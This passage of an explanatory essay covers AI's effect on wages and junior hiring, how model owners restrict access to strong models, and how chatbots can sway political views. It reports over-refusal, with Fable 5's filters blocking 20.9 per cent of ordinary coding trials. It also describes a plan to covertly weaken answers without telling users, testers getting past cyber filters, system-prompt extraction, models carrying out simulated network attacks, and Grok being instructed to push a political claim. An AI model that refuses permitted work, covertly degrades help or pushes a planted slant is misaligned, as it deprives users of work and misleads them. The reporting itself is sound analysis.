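Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then perform at least 8 × 10^25, and the world's computing power would have to grow 80,000-fold just to match them. On these figures, the collapse in labour's share is a long way off. Better algorithms could bring it about much sooner, since a machine may be able to do a job with far less computing than a brain uses.

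Total wages need not fall when labour's share of income does. Restrepo argues that they would be no lower than before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Since competitive markets put everyone to their most valuable use, workers outside such a zone must earn at least as much in total as they would inside it. The argument weakens if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy, though Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. Particular groups of workers could still lose pay even if total wages held up. If computing is plentiful and only a lack of suitable algorithms holds automation back, employers adopt each new ability as soon as it works, and a profession's pay drops suddenly when a model can do the last of that profession's tasks.

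Most income would go to the owners of computing, and Restrepo suggests either redistributing that income or treating computing as a public resource. If output would barely fall without workers, they would also no longer gain much by threatening to strike, which would weaken them in politics as well as in pay negotiations.

In Restrepo's model, owners of computing cannot set prices, so gatekeepers who can would change the results. If they charged a mark-up, AI would be a more expensive substitute for workers, so the wage ceiling would be higher and automation would come later. Part of the income that he assigns to computing would go to the owners of the AI models. His argument about total wages would need a new proof, since it relies on competitive markets arranging production efficiently. Workers could probably still fall back on an economy without AI, but only if they kept enough land, energy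 and tools to run one.

### Work that the ceiling does not cap

The wage ceiling applies only to tasks that a model can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the computing a machine would need for them and assume that automation starts with the least demanding. In their model, wages first rise and then fall. While enough tasks still require people, labour is scarce relative to capital, and automating the easy tasks makes people's work on the hard ones more valuable. Once automation passes a threshold, labour is no longer scarce and wages drop.

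Physical work could keep the economy below that threshold for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) notes that seeing, moving and handling objects come easily to people but can take machines enormous amounts of computing. If essential physical tasks are expensive enough to automate, people will keep doing them for a long time, and labour will keep a positive share of income. The paper presents this as a correction to Restrepo, claiming that he assumes every task costs the same to automate, but his model already lets the cost vary. People keep such work forever only if machines can never do it or computing stops growing, and Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do it and that computing will keep growing. The disagreement is about whether those assumptions are realistic.

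Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best in the world, never tired and knew the patient perfectly. He expects that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch in most cases. Where that was too expensive, people would keep the work but earn less than it would cost to automate it. This may be right for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. It is less convincing for a wedding singer or a priest, whose clients may care who performs the service as well as how good it is. If clients refuse a machine at any price, the price of AI labour does not cap the wage, which depends instead on how many people offer the service and how much clients can spend. In an economy where most income goes to a few owners, much of that spending would have to come from them.

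AI can also raise a worker's output without replacing her, and a mark-up then lowers her earnings. Suppose a consultant earns $600 for a report that takes her ten hours, or $60 an hour. A model then becomes able to do the eight hours of drafting with 16 million tokens, leaving her two hours of interviewing the client. If her fee stays the same and tokens cost $1 a million, she earns $292 an hour after paying for tokens. At $15 a million, the price that protects the newspaper's writer from replacement, she earns $180 an hour, or $112 less. But if consultants can now produce five times as many reports and clients don't want that many, her fee might fall to $100. She would then earn $42 an hour even with tokens at $1 a million, less than the $60 she earned before.

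Managers seem to distinguish between work that AI can replace and work that it can only assist. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026 and asked managers to imagine that their firm needed more capacity for entry-level work. One randomly chosen group read about standardised tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research, and the other read about tasks that call for judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers who read about the judgement tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and attached slightly more importance to human checking. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference in tasks very probably caused the difference in answers. But the managers were describing what they would do, and the study did not observe whom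 they hired.

### Jobs for young workers since 2022

If AI labour has begun to limit what employers will pay, the effect should appear first among beginners, who do much of the standardised work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in all, every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could plausibly affect.

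The study found no general loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

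Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so the gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Base pay did not change in the same way. These findings fit the wage ceiling if employers respond to cheaper AI by leaving junior posts unfilled rather than cutting starting salaries. They would also fit any other cause that made beginners less attractive to hire.

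Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models provide more specific evidence that AI is a cause. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used them to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where people mostly work alongside it. Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. It did not decline similarly where people mostly work alongside Claude, and employment of workers over 40 tended to grow there.

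Remote work is the main rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that a firm hires a beginner partly as an investment, which pays off once she has learned the job. Working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so the investment becomes less attractive. Remote work also spread through much the same occupations as AI. Software developers rank near the top for both and electricians near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

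Lambert and Schindler tested the two explanations on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they examined each explanation separately, a difference of two standard deviations in an occupation's exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires. When they examined both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later. Fortune (2026) reports that entry-level hiring fell by 14 to 29 per cent, depending on the country, while senior hiring rose by 5 to 21 per cent.

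The timing also raises doubts about the AI explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Using US government records, Tucker (2026) found in *You're (not) Hired* that hiring of workers aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release in the industry and state combinations most exposed to AI. Employment of these workers fell by 12 per cent over the next ten quarters. The records support the pattern in the ADP data. But few employers could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within weeks, so the immediate drop suggests that something else contributed.

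Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. In a longer-running sample of firms, employment of young workers had fallen by 17.9 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, and allowing for remote work reduced this only to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted everyone employed, whereas Lambert and Schindler looked at new hires, and their data end in 2025. The gap in the ADP data has kept widening since then, which is hard to explain by a shift to remote work that began in 2020.

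Education made a bigger difference. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell to 9.1 points. When they also allowed for remote work and interest rates, it fell to 8.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to tell which is true, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal.

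Other studies have found weaker evidence of an effect on young workers. Rost and Stephany report that Fairlie and Wu, in a working paper of September 2026, found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. This is compatible with the ADP findings, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. Rost and Stephany also cite a study of job advertisements in 110 economies by economists at the International Monetary Fund. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for the more exposed occupations declined compared with others, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. Together, the studies make it likely that young people find it harder to enter office occupations than they did in 2022, and plausible that AI is part of the reason, but they do not show how large a part.

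None of these studies separates the effect of concentrated ownership from that of automation. They compare occupations, regions or firms by their exposure to AI or to remote work, and none measures the owners' mark-ups. Models also became cheaper and more capable over the same years, so the timing of the job losses cannot show which change mattered. A researcher would need a case where the price of AI labour changed but its abilities did not, such as a price cut on an existing model. The researcher could then check whether employers hired fewer of the people whose work that model does. To measure the effect of in-house use, the researcher would need to track wages in a trade before and after a model owner entered it and stopped supplying the existing firms.

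## Who may use the strongest models, and who decides

Being able to pay is often not enough to get access to the strongest models, a limit that the wage calculations left out. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The output price was more than four times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol in August, but only customers Anthropic had chosen could buy access.

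Owners limit access in at least six ways, which differ in how much the user learns and what an unhappy user can do.

| Limit | Who decides | What the user learns | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The owner, under pressure from rivals | The price list | Buy elsewhere, or negotiate if the account is large |
| List of approved users | The owner, sometimes with a government | Applicants hear the result; others may never learn the criteria | Ask the owner again |
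| Identity check | The owner | Which documents to supply, and the result | Reapply with better evidence |
| Blocking or rerouting a request | The owner, through classifiers | Usually that a block occurred; if the limit is hidden, nothing | Apply for an exemption, where one exists |
| Ban on building rival models | The owner, in its terms of use | The terms | Negotiate, or go to court |
| Cutting off a business customer | The owner, within the contract | A notice with a date | Negotiate, or go to court |

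No independent body reviews these decisions unless a dispute reaches a court, which would mainly consider whether the owner had complied with its contract and competition law. Governments can also block all access to a model. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two of its models.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) combines a list with identity checks. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, and each higher tier relaxes more of the filters that normally block requests about hacking. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply for it with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The middle tier covers authorised attacks that test the security of computer systems. The highest covers such tests on power grids, interbank transfers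 and similar systems, and Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic, which can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. An attacker could use such a model to break into the same systems, and Anthropic expected other developers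 to have equally capable models soon.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all American. Anthropic chose the partners itself but suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work of this kind. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent the next two months privately lobbying Anthropic.

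In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its first group of partners did not represent power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware well. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in those industries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect favours organisations whose software many others run, and leaves out small companies, independent researchers and local hospitals.

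The case for letting defenders go first depends on timing. A software maker that finds a flaw before attackers do can fix it once and protect everyone who installs the update. If both sides got the model on the same day, an attacker would need only one unfixed flaw, while defenders would have to verify each finding, write a fix and persuade users to install it. The head start therefore has to last long enough for defenders to make the fixes. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

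Repairing flaws has turned out to be slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in an update of 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that verifying and patching them now limited progress. If defenders know of 10,000 flaws and can repair 1,000 a month, 4,000 remain open after six months, and finding more only adds to the backlog. New partners help most if they repair their own software instead of sending more reports to the same few volunteers. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). These credits pay for using the model on repairs, but not for the maintainers' time.

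Independent tests support Anthropic's claim that these models are dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, on simulated computer networks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reproduces the findings. Mythos 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, as often as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is also the only model to have completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts. No model completed a further exercise that added basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them, but cautioned that its simulated networks had no human defenders.

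These results justify caution about general release, but they also suggest that Glasswing does little for some of the people most at risk. AISI's networks were vulnerable because of outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. Better code from Microsoft or Cisco doesn't stop people reusing passwords, and it helps with outdated software only if someone installs the update. Small organisations with weak security would need help with these basics as well as better software from Anthropic's partners.

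### From a list of customers to a filter on requests

A list of trusted users becomes less safe as it grows. If each approved organisation had a one in a thousand chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the yearly chance of at least one lapse would be about 5 per cent among 50 organisations (1 − 0.999^50) and about 18 per cent among 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced cyber abilities, and at that scale a lapse would be practically certain. Identity checks can lower the risk from each user, but an owner that wants to sell widely also has to limit what each user can do.

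On 9 June, Anthropic began offering one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to approved partners, while Fable 5, which has the same weights, went on general sale with additional classifiers. These screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on frontier AI development. For cybersecurity, a detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious cases to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Through the API, a blocked request fails by default and returns the category of reason for the block.

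Rerouting makes a large difference to what an attacker can do. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working attack. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic added the new cyber filters even though its safety framework did not require them and it had placed Mythos 5 in the lower of the framework's two risk tiers for hacking. Its published thresholds were therefore a poor guide to who would get which abilities.

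OpenAI had already divided its customers in a similar way. Axios reports that the company vetted security researchers and gave those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, for finding bugs, studying malware and reverse-engineering attacks. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. Ordinary customers lose less this way than under Glasswing, which kept all of Mythos Preview from them, including abilities unrelated to hacking.

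### The hidden limits on AI development

From the start, Anthropic told users when Fable 5 blocked requests about hacking or biology. But according to the first version of the system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the company planned to give less useful answers to requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building large-scale training systems or designing AI chips, without telling the user.

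Anthropic said it could do this by altering the user's prompt before it reached the model, by applying steering vectors, or by fine-tuning a small number of weights so that the model did worse on this kind of work. Steering vectors are sets of numbers that shift the model's internal activity towards a chosen behaviour.

Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Together, these figures imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, roughly 30 per cent or more of the affected organisations' requests would have received weakened answers. The actual share was probably lower, because organisations that develop AI tend to send more requests than others.

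Critics attacked the plan within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the plan "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about how the plan would affect AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The announced limits would have applied to such work mostly by mistake, but scientists would have had no way to tell when this happened.

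By 10 June, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company told developers that it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 from that week. Anthropic published a revised system card on 11 June.

Anthropic began telling users when the limit applied, but it kept the limit. The change may also have made the filters less accurate, since the spokesperson warned that they might block more legitimate requests while Anthropic refined them. A visible block also lets a determined rival reword a request until it gets through, which may be why Anthropic originally hid the limit. But hidden interference does harm that open refusal does not, because a researcher whose experiment fails cannot tell whether her idea or the model's help was bad.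 Even researchers whom the limit never affected would have had reason to doubt their results.

### Cursor's new owner

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX was about who owned Cursor, a coding tool that was an OpenAI customer, rather than what Cursor's users asked the model to do. SpaceX announced its purchase of Cursor in June and completed it in August, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5 together in July, before the purchase was complete.

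OpenAI announced the cut-off in August with the longest notice its contract allowed, which gave programmers 11 weeks to prepare for losing the existing models. But it stopped offering Cursor future models immediately, including Astra, so Cursor would have fallen behind competing tools that had Astra, including OpenAI's own Codex, well before the November deadline. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concludes that the decision turned access to models into a "competitive instrument".

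OpenAI had a specific reason to distrust SpaceX with its models. Musk had admitted a breach of terms under oath, and Benzinga reports that the breach was using distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so that it gains some of the same ability at lower cost. It takes business from the original developer and can spread dangerous abilities, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

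When the deadline came, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic. The December agreement then gave Cursor access to Astra too. The Standard reports that the agreement's protections cover both the models and their outputs, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to prevent further distillation. Because the details of those protections are undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX became a safer customer in those three months or just a more useful one. If OpenAI had cut off access, European cloud rules would have been little help, since The Next Web notes that they only protect customers who choose to leave a provider.

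### Telling danger from rivalry

Owners worry about both danger and competition, and looking at whom a rule admits helps to show which worry it serves. An owner worried only about danger would admit a competitor that took good precautions and refuse a careless customer who posed no commercial threat, while an owner worried only about competition would do the opposite.

Glasswing looks mainly like a response to danger. Google sells models that compete with Claude, and Microsoft and Amazon have AI ambitions of their own, yet Anthropic gave all three access to Mythos Preview at the start. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour them, since all three sell Claude through their clouds. OpenAI's cyber limits on Astra also fit the danger explanation, because they apply to ordinary customers who have no plans to build a rival model.

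The limits on AI development are harder to classify. Anthropic says it fears speeding up other developers who build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". A rule based only on that fear would let a developer with good safeguards apply for an exemption, as a firm that tests clients' security can. But Anthropic describes the classifiers as a way to enforce its existing rule that no customer may build rival models. The company uses Mythos 5 extensively in its own research. A heading in the revised system card calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards".

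Anthropic could answer that it can enforce only a general ban because it has no way to inspect a rival's safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz concedes that the motive may be partly competitive but considers that legitimate too. Most companies do refuse to help their competitors. But if the public is to accept weaker competition in return for safety, it needs to know how much danger the ban prevents. A purely commercial refusal needs no such evidence and deserves no special deference.

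Rivalry seems to have played a larger part in OpenAI's decision on Cursor. OpenAI was willing to let programmers keep using its models inside Cursor through their own accounts, so it evidently did not consider that use dangerous. It objected to SpaceX, a competitor that now owned the AI company that had copied from OpenAI. The ban on distillation is the clearest example of a rule that serves both safety and competitive purposes, because a successful copy costs the model's owner sales and puts the model's abilities beyond the owner's control.

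### Who bears the costs

Anthropic made Fable 5's filters broad so that it could launch the model sooner, and they affect even ordinary programming. In Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that models carry out by typing commands, 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 per cent, Fable 5 84.3 and Mythos 5 88.0, so Fable 5 improved on the older model by 1.6 points and Mythos 5 by 5.3. Some of the tasks may have involved security, so some refusals may have been correct, but customers who bought Fable 5 for this kind of work got less than a third of Mythos 5's improvement.

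The filters have since become less strict. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch and lets all users look for flaws in source code. However, Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if it did not intend the classifier to block that use. If an honest tester without approval asks for a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, the blocked request is not counted, because Anthropic intends to block such requests from anyone without approval.

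When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly honest users. Suppose attackers send 100 of every 100,000 security requests, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of theirs and 5 per cent of everyone else's. It would block 99 requests from attackers and 4,995 from honest users. The filter may still be worthwhile if one successful attack does more harm than thousands of delays, provided honest users can get an exemption quickly.

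Exemptions have become much easier for independent researchers to get. In April, Anthropic chose about 50 organisations for Mythos Preview. By October, an individual with a paid account could apply for the latest Mythos models. But Anthropic limits individuals to the lowest tier, which does not cover attacking a client's systems with the client's permission, and a security consultant who works alone needs to do this for her trade. If she forms a company, it can qualify for the middle tier with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. Without either, it must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers. It also needs separate approval to work for clients. Larger firms will often have the necessary papers already, and a firm that has the model can more easily find the flaws that earn catalogue credits.

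Anthropic also sells security tools. Its Claude Security product, which scans code and proposes repairs, has used Mythos 5.1 since September and is available to all Enterprise customers. Companies that cannot get Mythos directly lose less, because they can still have their code checked this way. But a security company that wants to build its own product on the restricted abilities must ask Anthropic, a potential competitor, for permission. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers put their own questions to the model. Axios observes that selective access lets the two leading developers make money from hacking abilities while keeping them from attackers, as both companies consider selling shares to the public.

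Outsiders can check some of the safety claims behind the limits. Anthropic described its cyber filters as extremely difficult to break and cited a public contest in which about 100,000 attempts produced no method that worked on most tasks. AISI's testers got past the filters for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. The results are compatible because contestants had no API access and could not go back a step after a block. Still, the contest alone would have made the filters look stronger than they were. The public knows about AISI's findings only because Anthropic gave the institute access and published them.

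The danger that Anthropic cites for its limits on AI development is harder to verify. It depends on how much the models speed up research, and Anthropic withholds some of its internal measurements of this for competitive reasons. Anthropic judges that AI helps considerably with some tasks but falls well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reached a compatible conclusion about Mythos 5's capabilities, but said that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from the developer. A rival laboratory could not easily settle the question with Fable 5, because the experiment would consist of the kind of requests that Anthropic redirects to Opus 4.8.

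## How model owners can shape what people read and believe

Model owners influence the answers chatbots give as well as the requests they refuse, and a user who meets an open refusal at least knows that something is missing. Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots questions each week, some of them about politics. Experiments provide strong evidence that AI models can change people's minds. There is good evidence that one company changed its chatbot's political output, but very little that any owner has shifted public opinion this way. Studies disagree on whether a shared default narrows what people read.

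### Where an owner can steer an answer

After training a model on text, a developer tunes it with example answers and with ratings of which answers are better. The choice of texts, examples and raters affects the model's politics, whether or not the developer intends this. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked untuned and tuned versions of three models survey questions about American policy. On a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4, two of the untuned models scored near the centre and the third leaned towards the Democrats. The tuned versions all scored about −2.75. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer publishes the weights of both versions. They can measure the slant of a closed model's answers, but only the owner has the records to trace its cause.

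Developers also write rules for how a model should behave and train it to follow them. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Outsiders can read these documents but cannot see all the examples and ratings used to train a model to follow a principle such as even-handedness.

The quickest way for a model's owner to change its answers is to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, because this requires no retraining. Most users never see the system prompt, though some have tricked chatbots into revealing it. In May 2025, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies checked that had made their system prompts public.

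When a chatbot searches the web, its owner's software also affects which pages it reads and cites. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that the AI-based ones differed sharply in the sources they cited. Users can open the cited pages but cannot see which others the system passed over, or why. The study did not measure whether these choices favoured a political side.

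Refusals are easier to see, but a user who is refused a speech against a new tax doesn't know whether the model would have written one in favour. Finding out whether the model treats the two sides differently requires trying both requests many times.

### How well models persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who had strong reasons to persuade. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically spent 14 minutes talking with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

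The models beat every group of people. Their advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers, 4.6 points over elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points over 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and they moved people by 6.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and one with the AI model by about 21 pence.

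The models' advantage over human debaters seems to come from the amount of information they supply. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Whether a persuasive model's claims are true therefore depends mostly on whoever trains and instructs it.

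Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Daily use of an assistant might renew or strengthen the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that to future research. Their participants were also paid volunteers, and people outside a survey may not spend 14 minutes reading long political messages.

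Hackenburg and colleagues see a risk to the balance of power even if everyone can use the same model. If both sides of a campaign need the most persuasive model, its owner can influence the result by deciding which positions it can be used to argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

### A slant in an ordinary assistant

An owner could influence its users without debating them, by slanting the assistant they consult for information. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this on 299 American Democrats and Republicans. In one task, participants asked a chatbot about little-known political topics, and in another they used its advice to divide a city budget. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to take liberal or conservative positions.

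In the experiment reported in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Democrats who used a conservative chatbot cut education's share of a budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used a liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants who recognised the bias were no less affected by it. According to the paper, the slant worked mainly through framing, such as presenting an issue as one of security or of fairness. Checking the chatbots' facts would have missed much of it.

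A model's slant may matter much less when nobody has told the model to argue for it. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute conversation with a model. The researchers picked models that already leaned one way on the topic. In some conversations, a system prompt told the model to argue for that side, and in others the model only had to stay on topic. The instruction to argue raised the models' persuasive effect by 10.6 percentage points. Without it, the same models had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

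Many researchers find that chatbots' normal answers lean left, but this is weak evidence that chatbots are moving their users to the left. The lean may have more influence on subjects people know little about. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on little-known topics that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing.

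AI assistants that finish people's sentences can change their opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one answer moved towards it, both in what they wrote and in a later survey. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two further experiments with 2,582 people. Their abstract appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes shifted by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

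*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, from Neuroscience News, reports that telling participants about the autocomplete's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Warnings work better in conversations. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. When participants had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it still changed their views, but by 28 per cent less, and they argued back more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning also gave some protection. Warnings may work better in conversations because people can argue with a chatbot, whereas someone who is busy writing may not notice that a suggested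 phrase contains an opinion.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Researchers chose the slant in all these experiments. The best-documented case of a company changing its own chatbot's political output is Grok, which Elon Musk's xAI had built into the social network X. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt. Grok then began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including a video of a cat drinking water.

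xAI said that the change was unauthorised and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok's "White Genocide" Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*. The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reports. This time it promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without a review.

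Musk also openly sought to change Grok's politics. He announced a version that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and asked users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok appeared to shift to the right after the change.

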